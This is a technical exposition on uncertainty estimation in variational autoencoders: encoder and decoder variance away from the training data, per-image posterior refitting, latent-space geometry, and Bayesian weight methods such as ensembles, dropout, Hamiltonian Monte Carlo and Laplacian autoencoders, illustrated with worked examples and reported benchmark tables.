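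A ReLU network's output can become nearly linear a short distance outside the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to the outputs of ReLU networks along rays from the origin, beyond the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation. Their slopes differed between directions, so the same encoder could become overconfident in one direction and underconfident in another.

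#### When the variance does not explode

This behaviour depends on the activation function. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on a parabola. With GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the outputs grew linearly on both sides of the training range in 14 of 15 runs. With sigmoid units, one network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the parabola's value at the edge of the training range was 9. A sigmoid encoder's variance would therefore not grow exponentially, but it could still level off at the wrong value.

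Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer, also limits the output. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded for any input, and they found the same in experiments on finite networks. But a bound on the log-variance only weakly limits the variance, which can be anywhere from 0.0067 to 148 if the log-variance stays between −5 and 5.

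Hein and colleagues point out that their result doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded between 0 and 1. Two 784-pixel images can be at most √784 = 28 units apart, which still leaves room for the ten units in the example. Other data, such as sensor readings, have no such limit.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from high-dimensional inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, network outputs often moved towards a constant, usually one close to the best prediction that ignores the input. They trained some networks to predict a mean and a variance for a known label, and the predicted variance rose as the inputs differed more from the training data. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

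For a VAE encoder, however, the best constant output isn't wide. If the exact posteriors are Gaussian, the constant q that minimises the average KL( q ‖ p(z|x) ) has, for each latent variable,

1/σ² = average over training images of the posterior precision

In the one-pixel model, every exact posterior has variance 0.2, so the best constant posterior also has variance 0.2. The variance of the label predictor in Kang and colleagues' experiments rises when its output doesn't depend on its input, because it then has to cover the whole spread of labels. The ELBO uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence, which doesn't require q to cover the spread of posterior means. An encoder that falls back on its best constant posterior for an unfamiliar image would therefore produce an ordinary width. This might explain why the standard VAE's width hardly changed in Catoni and colleagues' experiment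 with badly corrupted X-rays.

In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) conclude more generally that networks that output a mean and a variance are unreliable away from the training data, and they note that VAE encoders are of this type. The exponential formula shows how severe the error can be, but one has to measure a particular encoder to know whether its output distributions become too narrow, too wide or roughly constant in width.

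### Refitting the posterior for each input

The direct repair is to return to per-image optimisation for new inputs. The user freezes the decoder, takes the encoder's μ and σ as a starting point, and adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent on the ELBO for that one image. Any gain in the ELBO again brings the approximate posterior closer to the exact one. (A method called likelihood regret uses the size of such an improvement to score how unfamiliar an input is.)

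For example, suppose the encoder in the one-pixel model outputs a variance of 0.0013 when the correct value is 0.2. The gradient of the ELBO with respect to the log-variance is ½(1 − 5σ²), where σ² is the encoder's variance. This gradient is positive at 0.0013, so gradient ascent increases the variance. With a step size of 1, the variance reaches 0.11 after ten steps and 0.20 after twenty. If the encoder had output 30, the gradient would be negative and the variance would shrink, but the steps would have to be smaller to avoid overshooting.

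Zhang and colleagues tested refitting for image compression, where a higher ELBO means a smaller file. On MNIST, seven steps per image matched the benefit of their improved encoder but more than doubled the compression time. On CIFAR-10, eight steps increased compression time by 46%. Pollastro and colleagues review semi-amortised VAEs, which also use such steps during training and so need more memory and computation.

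Refitting removes the amortisation gap, including the part that appears only on new data, if the optimisation finds q*. It leaves the approximation gap, because the result is still a Gaussian with independent latent variables. When the exact posterior has two separate peaks, gradient ascent may settle on either one, and a poor starting point from the encoder can lead it to the lower peak. Cremer and colleagues also started from the prior, which gives a second candidate, and the user can keep the one with the higher ELBO.

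Refitting can also make the posterior narrower. An encoder whose log-variance happens to slope upwards may give the shoe a variance of 30, which would alert a user that something is wrong. If the exact posterior under the digit decoder has a variance of 0.2, refitting removes that warning. The new variance better describes the uncertainty about which latent value produced the shoe, but only under the false assumption that the decoder produced it.

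The same limitation applies when the decoder is correct only within the training range. In the earlier example where the slope drops beyond z = 3, refitting can't move the interval towards the true value of about 17, because even the exact posterior under the original decoder misses it.

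## Decoder variance away from the training data

If a decoder predicts a variance as well as a mean for every pixel, the variance can indicate where its output is unreliable, including where the decoder is wrong outside the training range. Each pixel x then follows a Gaussian with mean μ(z) and variance σ²(z), both of which a network computes from z. If the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.01, the pixel should lie between about 0.40 and 0.80 in 95% of cases. This interval describes how far the original pixel may be from the decoder's mean in a reconstruction, or how much the pixel should vary between samples when the image is generated from a random z.

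In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) informally surveyed public VAE code and found that a constant decoder variance of 1 was common.

### Why training leaves the variance uncontrolled

Maximum likelihood chooses the mean and variance that minimise, for each pixel,

½ log σ² + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

For a given mean, the variance that maximizes the likelihood is the squared error, (x − μ)². Near the training codes the mean fits well, so the learned variance is small. It is often too small, because the mean tends to fit training images better than new ones. If the typical error is 0.05 on training images and 0.1 on new images, the learned variance is 0.0025, and a nominal 95% interval contains a new pixel only about 67% of the time. If the mean reproduces a training image exactly, the likelihood grows without limit as the variance goes to zero. Segonne and colleagues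 note that practical implementations therefore rely on an arbitrary minimum variance.

The variance also affects how the network learns the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − x)/σ², so the same error produces a gradient 100 times as large at a variance of 0.01 as at a variance of 1. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* describes a resulting "rich-get-richer" cycle, in which the network predicts a high variance where its mean is poor, and the high variance then shrinks the gradient that would correct the mean.

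The ELBO evaluates the decoder only at latent values drawn from the encoder's posteriors, so training hardly constrains the decoder's variance far from the training codes. Training also hardly constrains the encoder's variance for unfamiliar images. In *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) fitted a VAE with two latent variables to MNIST. The model gave high variance to details such as edges, but its smallest variances were far from the data.

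Miani and colleagues argue that this is also a poor solution in terms of likelihood. Since p(x) averages over all values of z, a VAE is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, and the prior fixes their weights. A Gaussian centred far from the data can contribute to the data's likelihood only if it is wide. For example, the density at a data point at 0 of a Gaussian centred at 3 is practically zero if the variance is 0.01, 0.004 if it is 1, and 0.081 if it is 9. In this example, the density is highest at a variance of 9, the squared distance, and falls to 0.013 at a variance of 900, although Miani and colleagues write that the variance should be as large as possible away from the data.

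For images, this incentive is extremely weak. Suppose the decoder's mean is off by 0.1 per pixel at a nearby z and by 0.3 at a distant one, and the variance is optimal at both. Over 784 pixels, the log density of the image is 861 nats lower at the distant z, which therefore adds almost nothing to p(x). Even this small contribution doesn't raise the ELBO. A larger variance at the distant z increases log p(x), but it also moves some of the exact posterior there, which widens the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO by the same amount.

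### Four changes to variance networks

The same failure occurs in ordinary regression. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, generated points from the curve y = x sin x, with noise whose standard deviation grew from 0.3 at x = 0 to 3.0 at x = 10. A network's mean fitted the curve almost perfectly. Its variance was much too small within this range and didn't increase outside it, where the mean was poor. They proposed four changes:

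1. Training batches contain groups of neighbouring points. A mean fitted to two observations leaves, on average, only half of the true variance as squared error, and a mean fitted to one leaves none. An isolated point in a random batch therefore gives almost no information about the variance. Weights correct for the fact that the new scheme selects some points more often than others.
2. Training never updates the mean and the variance at the same time. While the variance network learns, it can treat the mean as known.
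3. The network outputs a distribution over the variance, an inverse-gamma distribution, instead of one value. Averaging over it turns the Gaussian for the data into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when there is little evidence about the variance.
4. Far from the data, the variance approaches a value η chosen in advance.

For a decoder, the last change has the form

σ²(z) = (1 − ν(δ)) σ²_net(z) + ν(δ) η

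Here σ²_net is the network's output, and δ is the distance from z to the nearest of a set of reference points that represent the training codes. The weight ν rises from about 0.001 at δ = 0 towards 1, along an S-shaped curve with a learned scale γ. With η = 1, γ = 0.5 and a network output of 0.01 everywhere, the variance is 0.011 at a reference point, 0.06 at a distance of 2 and 0.96 at a distance of 5. The training data can show how far from the reference points the variance has to stay low, but they contain little information about how fast it should rise beyond that.

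With all four changes, the network had the highest test log-likelihood on 10 of 13 regression datasets. On a dataset of concrete strengths, for example, its log-likelihood was −1.78, compared with −4.23 for a standard variance network. Detlefsen and colleagues also used more than 130 years of daily temperatures, because the spread across years directly estimates the true variance for each date. Their network had the smallest average error in variance, closely followed by a Gaussian process and an ensemble of networks.

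When Detlefsen and colleagues applied the changes to a VAE's decoder, the test log-likelihood rose from 1,915 to 2,018 nats on MNIST. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, it rose only from 3,606 to 3,614, with a standard error of about 8. They left the encoder's variance for future work.

Most of these gains were measured on test data from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. In experiments that added one change at a time to a standard network, the neighbouring batches and the inverse-gamma distribution helped most. The evidence for the fourth change comes mainly from plots. On the sine-curve problem, the full method was the only one of six that captured the growing noise without underestimating it and had high variance outside the data. In a VAE trained on two artificial half-moons, the decoder's variance was low along the moons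 and high elsewhere.

Later comparisons were less favourable to the 2019 method. Segonne and colleagues tested nine methods on 12 regression datasets, each with and without gaps in the training data. The 2019 method had the best log-likelihood in 4 of the 24 cases, 3 of them with gaps. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* cites a 2020 finding that the method's combined changes can severely overestimate the variance in high-dimensional settings. Detlefsen and colleagues had themselves warned that distances often become uninformative in high dimensions.

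### Precision that decays with distance

Two years earlier, Arvanitidis and colleagues had built the increase in variance directly into the decoder. Their network models the precision, 1/σ², as a sum of bumps called radial basis functions (RBFs):

1/σ²(z) = Σ w_k exp( −λ_k ‖z − c_k‖² ) + ζ

The centres c_k come from grouping the training codes into clusters. The weights w_k are positive, with a separate set for each pixel, and ζ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Far from all the centres every bump vanishes, and the variance approaches 1/ζ. The width of each bump depends on the average distance r_k between a cluster's codes and its centre:

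λ_k = 1 / (2a²r_k²)

The user chooses a. The table shows the variance around a single centre with r = 0.5, w = 100 and ζ = 0.01.

| Distance from the centre | Variance, a = 1 | Variance, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 |

Training holds the encoder and the decoder's mean fixed while fitting the weights, so the variance near the codes comes from the data. The increase farther out follows from the formula, regardless of how well the decoder works there. At a distance of 2, doubling a reduces the variance by a factor of about 300. The largest values can't be calibrated, since a pixel that always lies between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. A variance of 100 can only serve as a warning that z is far from the training codes.

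Arvanitidis and colleagues tested the method on MNIST zeros and ones, changing the variance function but keeping the same mean function. The average log-likelihood of held-out digits was −68.25 nats when an ordinary network modelled the variance and −50.34 when RBFs did. They attribute the gain to the high variance in regions without codes. But values of z far from the codes contribute almost nothing to the likelihood of a well-reconstructed digit, so the gain more likely comes from digits near the edge of the training codes, or from differences between the two variance functions close to the codes.

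### Training on pseudo-inputs

Segonne and colleagues argue that such architectures are hard to tune and lack a principled basis. They instead train an ordinary variance network using pseudo-inputs, which are artificial inputs placed where there are no data. Since a decoder's input is z, its pseudo-inputs are points in latent space.

The method first trains the encoder and the decoder's mean until they converge. The aggregate posterior then shows where the codes are dense. Each pseudo-input starts at a point drawn from this distribution, and gradient descent moves it towards lower density. If the codes follow a standard normal, for example, a pseudo-input that starts at 1.5 moves outwards to where codes are rare. Finally, the method trains the decoder's variance on the real images and the pseudo-inputs together.

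The decoder outputs a gamma distribution over each pixel's precision, with parameters α(z) and β(z). Averaging over the precision gives a Student's t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom and

variance = β/(α − 1) = (β/α) × α/(α − 1)

Segonne and colleagues interpret the first factor as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. For real images, the loss is the usual negative ELBO plus a KL divergence between the gamma distribution and a fixed prior over precision. For pseudo-inputs, the loss is only this KL divergence, because there is no image to reconstruct. For example, if α = 11 and β = 0.1 near the codes, the variance there is 0.01 and the epistemic factor is 1.1. If the prior has α = 1.5 and β = 0.05, training pulls the variance at the pseudo-inputs towards 0.1 and the epistemic factor towards 3. These higher values come from the prior, and the decoder's error is not measured at the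 pseudo-inputs.

The pseudo-inputs don't have to fill the whole empty region. Segonne and colleagues measured the average KL divergence from the prior outside the training data on two regression datasets, one about power plants and one about white wine. Lower values mean the network follows the prior more closely.

| Pseudo-inputs | Power plants | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
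| Just outside the data | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Far from the data | 0.023 | 0.941 |

Pseudo-inputs near the boundary therefore worked best, but nothing in the network's form guarantees that its variance stays at the prior's level farther out.

The results for image VAEs were mixed:

| Dataset | Log-likelihood, Gaussian VAE | Log-likelihood, new method | Sample error, Gaussian VAE | Sample error, new method |
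|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2,216 | 2,350 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| SVHN | 4,305 | 4,133 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,931 | 2,669 | 0.154 | 0.129 |

The likelihood improved only on FashionMNIST. Segonne and colleagues suggest that a single prior for all pixels and colour channels doesn't suit colour images. The sample error, which is the root mean squared difference between an image and a random sample from its reconstruction, improved on all three datasets. But its square is the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so a decoder can lower it just by predicting less variance, and it can't show whether the variance is calibrated.

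All these methods require someone to choose the variance far from the codes, whether as 1/ζ, as η or through a prior. The training images don't determine this value, because none of them has a code there. One could estimate it by withholding a group of images from training and measuring the decoder's errors on them, much as one can test a Gaussian-process kernel on deleted video frames. But this would assume that the withheld images resemble the unfamiliar ones.

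#### What refitting does with a variable variance

If the decoder's variance rises away from the training codes, refitting the posterior of an unfamiliar image can move its code away from them too. Suppose a decoder trained on digits has a mean that is wrong by about 0.32 per pixel for a photograph of a shoe, whatever the value of z. Its variance is 0.01 among the training codes and 0.1 at a distance of 6 from the centre of the latent space. Moving the shoe's code from the centre to that distance raises the log-likelihood of the 784 pixels by about 2,600 nats and lowers the log density of the standard normal prior by only 18 nats. The exact posterior therefore lies outside the region of the training codes. With a constant decoder variance, the same move would not raise the likelihood.

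Segonne and colleagues observed this movement when they trained models on FashionMNIST and then refitted the encoder on MNIST digits. Before refitting, the encoder placed the digits among the codes for clothing, and the samples looked like clothing. After refitting, their method placed the digits outside that region, and the samples no longer looked like plausible clothing. The original codes did not show that the digits were unfamiliar, so a better decoder variance is of little use for unfamiliar images unless the user also refits the posterior.

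### Shortest paths through latent space

Hauberg (2018) shows in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* that the straight-line distances between codes are arbitrary. People often use these distances to compare images, or interpolate between two images along the straight line between their codes. Rotating each code about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin changes the distances between codes, but it leaves a standard normal prior unchanged, and the decoder can compensate for it. This arbitrariness is also a problem for variance formulas based on distance from the training codes, because two equally good VAEs could give different variances for the same decoded image.

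An alternative is to measure how much the decoded image changes along a path. For a decoder that outputs only a mean, a small step dz changes the image by a distance √(dz'J'J dz), where J is again the matrix of the decoder's slopes. Adding up these distances gives the length of the path. For a decoder with a variance, Arvanitidis and colleagues show that the average of J'J over the pixel noise is

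M = J_μ'J_μ + J_σ'J_σ

where J_μ and J_σ contain the slopes of the mean and the standard deviation. A path is therefore longer if the decoder's standard deviation changes along it.

When the training codes surround an empty region, a smooth decoder fills it with gradual changes between the images on either side, so the shortest path runs straight across it. An ordinary variance network doesn't prevent this, because it also interpolates smoothly. Hauberg compares this to measuring the temperature precisely at both poles and concluding that one knows it equally well at the equator.

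Hauberg tested this on 200 points from a circle, which he mapped into 1,000 dimensions with some noise. The correct shortest paths follow the circle. The table gives the average Hausdorff distance between the estimated and correct paths. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

| Decoder | Distance from the correct path |
|---|---|
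| Ordinary autoencoder | 2.83 |
| VAE with an ordinary variance network | 2.83 |
| VAE with RBF precision | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 |

Every model used the same latent positions, fixed in advance, so the experiment isolates the effect of the decoder. Hauberg still doubted that the RBF network fitted the data well, because two reasonable ways of measuring area in its latent space gave quite different results. He also questioned whether such a geometry is valid for a VAE, since the pixel noise at neighbouring values of z is independent, which makes the decoded surface not smooth.

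Arvanitidis and colleagues found that better distances improved the clustering of MNIST codes. They compared the clusters with the true digits using the F-measure, a score of clustering accuracy. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, it rose from 78% with straight-line distances to 94% with the new ones. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 65% to 81%. Random walks through the latent space also stayed near the training codes.

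These results depend on a very large increase in variance, which may not be realistic. Suppose the standard deviation of each of 784 pixels rises from 0.1 at the edge of a hole to 10 in the middle, as it could in the RBF example. A path across the hole then has a length of at least 554, while any two images with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart. If the standard deviation rises only to 0.32, a more plausible value for such pixels, the minimum length is about 12, and the shortest path might still cross the hole. The variance can therefore give good paths without being calibrated, and calibrating it may not keep paths out of empty regions.

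### Alternatives to a predicted variance

Later papers have tried to avoid using RBFs or predicting the variance directly. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (2021) notes that the width of the RBFs is hard to control in high-dimensional latent spaces, which makes the resulting distances unstable. It bases the distances on the prior instead. This prior has to be learned, because with a standard normal prior there can be holes between clusters of codes.

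Miani and colleagues suggest that uncertainty should perhaps be "a derived quantity rather than a predicted one". Their Laplacian autoencoder derives it from a distribution over the network's weights. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* derives it from the disagreement among decoders, without a distance formula or pseudo-inputs.

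## Adding uncertainty about the network weights

Suppose a linear decoder maps one latent variable to one pixel, and training happens to give it a slope of 2 both with 10 images and with 10,000. The two decoders are identical, so they output the same mean and variance at z = 6, even though the slope learned from 10 images could easily be wrong. Neither the decoder's variance nor the encoder's σ reflects this uncertainty about the slope, because both are computed with fixed weights.

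The Bayesian solution is to replace the single set of weights θ with a distribution over weights. Given training data D, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

A network therefore gets a high probability if it fits the training data and is plausible under a prior p(θ). This distribution has no closed form for a neural network, so practical methods produce a limited number of plausible networks and run each input through all of them. The networks have to give similar outputs near the training data because they all fit the same images, but their outputs can differ elsewhere.

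In the linear example, suppose the noise variance is 1, the prior over slopes is flat, and the training latent values are known draws from a standard normal. The slope then has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.32 after 10 images and 0.01 after 10,000. At z = 6, the standard deviation of the decoded mean across plausible decoders is about 1.9 after 10 images and 0.06 after 10,000.

However, the distribution covers only networks that the architecture allows. Suppose the real slope again drops from 2 to 1 beyond z = 3, so the true pixel value at z = 17 is 20. The linear decoder trained on 10,000 images predicts about 34. Sampling its slope adds a standard deviation of only 0.17, because every sampled decoder is a straight line. Neural networks can represent curves, so their predictions can vary more, but the architecture and the prior still limit the shape of those curves outside the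 training data.

### Disagreement and predicted noise

Suppose M equally plausible decoders each predict a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for a pixel, and let μ̄ be the average of the means. The pixel's total variance is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

The left-hand sum is the average predicted noise, which most papers call aleatoric uncertainty, and the right-hand sum is the disagreement between networks, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to five invented decoders at two latent values.

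| | Near the training codes | Far from them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Average predicted noise | 0.0100 | 0.0040 |
| Disagreement | 0.0002 | 0.0800 |
| Total variance | 0.0102 | 0.0840 |
| 95% interval | 0.40 to 0.80 | −0.07 to 1.07 |

Far from the codes, the predicted noise has fallen, which can happen when a variance network extrapolates badly. The decoder with mean 0.1 would alone give an interval of −0.02 to 0.22. The interval from all five decoders covers every possible pixel value, which is reasonable because they determine so little about the pixel there.

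Five networks give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. If the means are Gaussian, the estimated variance for one pixel has a standard error of about 71% of its value with five networks and 10% with 200. The formula also underestimates the variance by a fraction 1/M on average, which is 20% with five networks.

The same split applies to the codes that several encoders give an image, but only if the encoders share a coordinate system. Because rotation leaves a standard normal prior unchanged, one training run may place a digit at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), with decoders that compensate exactly. Both VAEs then reconstruct the same image, but the formula gives a disagreement of 0.25 in each latent variable. Independently trained VAEs should therefore be compared through their decoded images. Codes can be compared only if the networks share a decoder or stay close to a single trained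 solution.

### Ensembles and dropout

The simplest way to get several networks is to train the same architecture repeatedly from different random initial weights. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) used six networks in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, since earlier work found that the benefits usually level off at around five. They suggest that ensembles may work well because their members reach different minima of the loss, whereas typical Bayesian approximations stay near one. But each member requires its own training run. The members also aren't draws from p(θ|D), so their disagreement may overstate or understate the uncertainty about the weights.

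Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. It randomly switches off units in certain layers with probability p, during both training and inference, and uses the spread of the outputs over many passes as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

This spread depends directly on p. Suppose a pixel's value is a sum of contributions a_i from the units in one dropout layer, rescaled by 1/(1 − p) so that the average stays the same. Then

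variance over passes = p/(1 − p) × Σ a_i²

The factor in front is 0.25 for p = 0.2 and only 0.001 for p = 0.001, the rate Ebert and colleagues chose to protect accuracy. The formula has no explicit term for the number of training images. Inputs that produce small contributions get a small variance, which may explain why the dropout autoencoder that Miani and colleagues trained on clothing from Fashion-MNIST gave higher variance to clothing than to MNIST digits. Digits have fewer bright pixels, so they may activate the units less.

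### Bayesian VAEs

Sampling the weights gives a closer approximation to p(θ|D). In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) did this with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method moves the weights like a ball rolling, with friction and random kicks, over a landscape in which more probable networks lie lower. Over a long run, the ball spends time in each region roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability. They discarded the first pass through the training data and saved the weights after each later pass. The method needs log p(x|θ), which they replaced with the ELBO.

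They tested two versions. One samples only decoders and trains a single encoder for all of them. The other also samples encoders, on the grounds that a single encoder gives confidently wrong posteriors for unfamiliar inputs.

To decide whether an image x is unfamiliar, they estimate its likelihood under each sampled network and divide by the sum to get weights w_m that add up to 1. The score is

D = 1 / Σ w_m²

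This is the effective number of networks that explain the image, and a low D marks the image as unfamiliar. If five networks give log-likelihoods of −99.9, −100, −100, −100.1 and −100.2, they nearly agree and D = 4.95. If they give −100, −103, −105, −108 and −110, one network has almost all the weight and D = 1.11.

The table gives the AUROC of each score, for which guessing would give 0.5.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | D, one encoder | D, sampled encoders |
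|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight clothing classes | The other two classes | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling the decoder's weights, and sampling the encoder's changes little. Detection was much weaker for the two withheld clothing classes, which resemble the training data more than digits do. A deployed model would probably encounter inputs closer to these classes than to digits.

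Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also tested unfamiliar latent values, and found that disagreement worked better than two measures of distance from the prior or the training codes. They drew 10,000 latent values from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 and used an ensemble of clothing classifiers to label half of them in-distribution. Almost all of these values lie far outside a standard normal prior, including most of the half labelled in-distribution, so the test provides little evidence about the boundary of the training codes.

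#### Three ways to sample the decoder

Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Bayes by Backprop and SWAG. Bayes by Backprop learns a separate mean and standard deviation for every decoder weight by maximising an ELBO for the weights. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. They sampled 200 decoders with each method and scored each image by the standard deviation of its 200 log-likelihoods. They tested each pair of datasets in both directions, using each dataset in turn as the training data, because a score can look good in one direction by chance.

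The table gives AUROCs, with the average likelihood under the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for comparison.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average likelihood | Bayes by Backprop | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.404 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.199 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.933 | 0.947 | 0.593 |
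| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.604 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.713 |

With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the standard deviation did better than D in all four cases. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, D reached only 0.804. One likely reason is that D saturates. It is close to 1 whether the best network leads by 10 nats or 100, while the standard deviation keeps growing as the lead increases.

The log-likelihood can vary widely between decoders even when they disagree only slightly about the image. For a Gaussian decoder, changing a pixel's mean by a small amount δ changes the log-likelihood by about eδ/σ², where e is the reconstruction error at that pixel. A poor reconstruction therefore magnifies the effect of small disagreements, so the score could partly measure reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is unlikely to explain the result for digits under the clothing model, because the average likelihood under that model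 was usually higher for digits than for clothing.

SWAG's score of 0.199 means that its decoders usually differed more on the familiar clothing images than on digits. SWAG added almost nothing to the training time, while Bayes by Backprop took up to five times as long as an ordinary VAE. Glazunov and Zarras note that this is still faster than training more than five separate networks.

Earlier work left open whether disagreement between sampled decoders is related to holes in the latent space. Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, later found that unfamiliar images mostly map to such holes. Sampled decoders can disagree more there.

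### The Laplacian autoencoder

Disagreement in likelihood gives a warning score but no interval for a latent variable. The Laplacian autoencoder of Miani and colleagues gives a spread in both the latent space and the image. Its encoder outputs a single code, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but the weights of the encoder and decoder have a Gaussian distribution. Encoding the same image with many encoders sampled from this distribution produces a spread of codes.

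This cloud represents uncertainty about the encoder's weights, so with unlimited training data it would generally shrink to a point, even for a smudge that could be a 4 or a 9. It doesn't approximate the exact posterior of a VAE, and a full account of the latent uncertainty would also need the posterior width.

#### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation starts from trained weights θ* and fits a quadratic to the loss around them:

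loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)' H (θ − θ*)

If the loss is the negative log posterior, the weights are approximately Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A single weight with curvature 400 has a standard deviation of 0.05, while one with curvature 4 has a standard deviation of 0.5, because the data constrain it less.

For squared error with unit noise, the Hessian is approximately

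H ≈ λI + Σ J_n'J_n

where λ is the prior precision of the weights and J_n contains the slopes of the reconstruction of training image n with respect to the weights. The formula resembles the one for the posterior precision of z, with weights in place of latent variables. It adds up the evidence from all training images, so the weights become more certain as the dataset grows.

#### Fitting the Gaussian during training

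The version that needs less computation trains the autoencoder normally and computes H afterwards. Miani and colleagues found that its uncertainty grew with distance from the data but had little meaningful structure within the images. The individual sampled networks also performed poorly. When the reconstructions of many sampled networks were averaged, the squared error was 27.1, but the negative log-likelihood, which also penalises poor individual networks, was 283.

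Their online version makes the Gaussian part of training. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw one network from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute its reconstruction error on a batch of images, and move the Gaussian's mean to reduce the error.
3. Compute the curvature h for that batch, and replace H with (1 − a)H + h.

Training now favours regions of weight space where nearby networks also reconstruct well. With the exact diagonal of the Hessian, the negative log-likelihood fell from 283 to 25.8, while the squared error fell only from 27.1 to 25.7.

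The constant a gradually reduces the influence of old curvature, which would otherwise accumulate until the weights had no uncertainty left. If h stays constant, H settles at h/a, so a tenfold increase in a makes every weight's standard deviation about 3.2 times as large. The absolute size of the latent cloud therefore depends on the choice of a, much as the scale of the widths in a β-VAE depends on β. Miani and colleagues used a = 0.0001.

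#### A diagonal that scales to images

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with 10^12 entries, so the method keeps only the diagonal. Even the exact diagonal takes a lot of memory to compute for large images, because a matrix with a row and a column for every output must be passed back through the network. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 outputs, so this matrix has about 151 million entries. In a test with a five-layer network, computing the exact diagonal used up the memory of an 11-gigabyte graphics card when colour images reached roughly 36 by 36 pixels.

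Miani and colleagues keep only the diagonal of this intermediate matrix too, so memory and time grow linearly with the number of pixels. With online training, the approximation did as well as the exact diagonal (25.9 against 25.8). In convolutional networks, they use the exact calculation for the small layers near the code and the approximation elsewhere. This let them train on 64-by-64 photographs of faces.

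#### Detection and half-hidden digits

Miani and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar images by training models on Fashion-MNIST and then giving them MNIST digits. The online version could distinguish digits from clothing using either the spread of the codes or the spread of the reconstructions. It also outperformed the other models when all of them used likelihood-based scores. However, every model in this test had only two latent variables, far fewer than most image VAEs. A more flexible model might reconstruct digits better or place them differently in the latent space.

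The calibration test used MNIST digits with only the lower half visible. The bottom of a 7 can look like the bottom of a 9, so a good model should sometimes complete the image as a 7 and sometimes as a 9. Each model filled in the missing half several times, and a digit classifier averaged its predictions over the completed images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and expected calibration error.

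| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without filling in | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| VAE | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Dropout autoencoder | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble of five autoencoders | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Laplacian, fitted afterwards | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Laplacian, online | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The online version needed only one training run to match the ensemble. Its advantage over the VAE is less informative, because Miani and colleagues trained the VAE with a KL weight of 0.001. With a fixed decoder, that weight makes the posteriors of well-determined latent variables about one-thirtieth as wide as a weight of 1 would, so the VAE's completions were unlikely to vary much. As with the Multivariate VAE, the test measures a classifier's calibration, not the coverage of latent intervals.

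### Weight changes that leave the training fit unchanged

A diagonal Gaussian treats the weights as independent, which they are not. In the small network f(x) = w₁ × ReLU(w₂x) with both weights equal to 1, raising w₁ to 1.25 and lowering w₂ to 0.8 leaves every output unchanged, but raising both to 1.25 increases the output for positive inputs by 56%. Sampling the weights independently can't make w₂ more likely to fall when w₁ rises. To keep the training fit, the Gaussian has to be narrow in both weights, so it leaves out many networks that fit equally well.

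This may be one reason the Laplace approximation produced poor networks when fitted after training. It can't be the only one, because an approximation that keeps some correlations within each layer did far worse in the same experiment, with a negative log-likelihood of 9,684.

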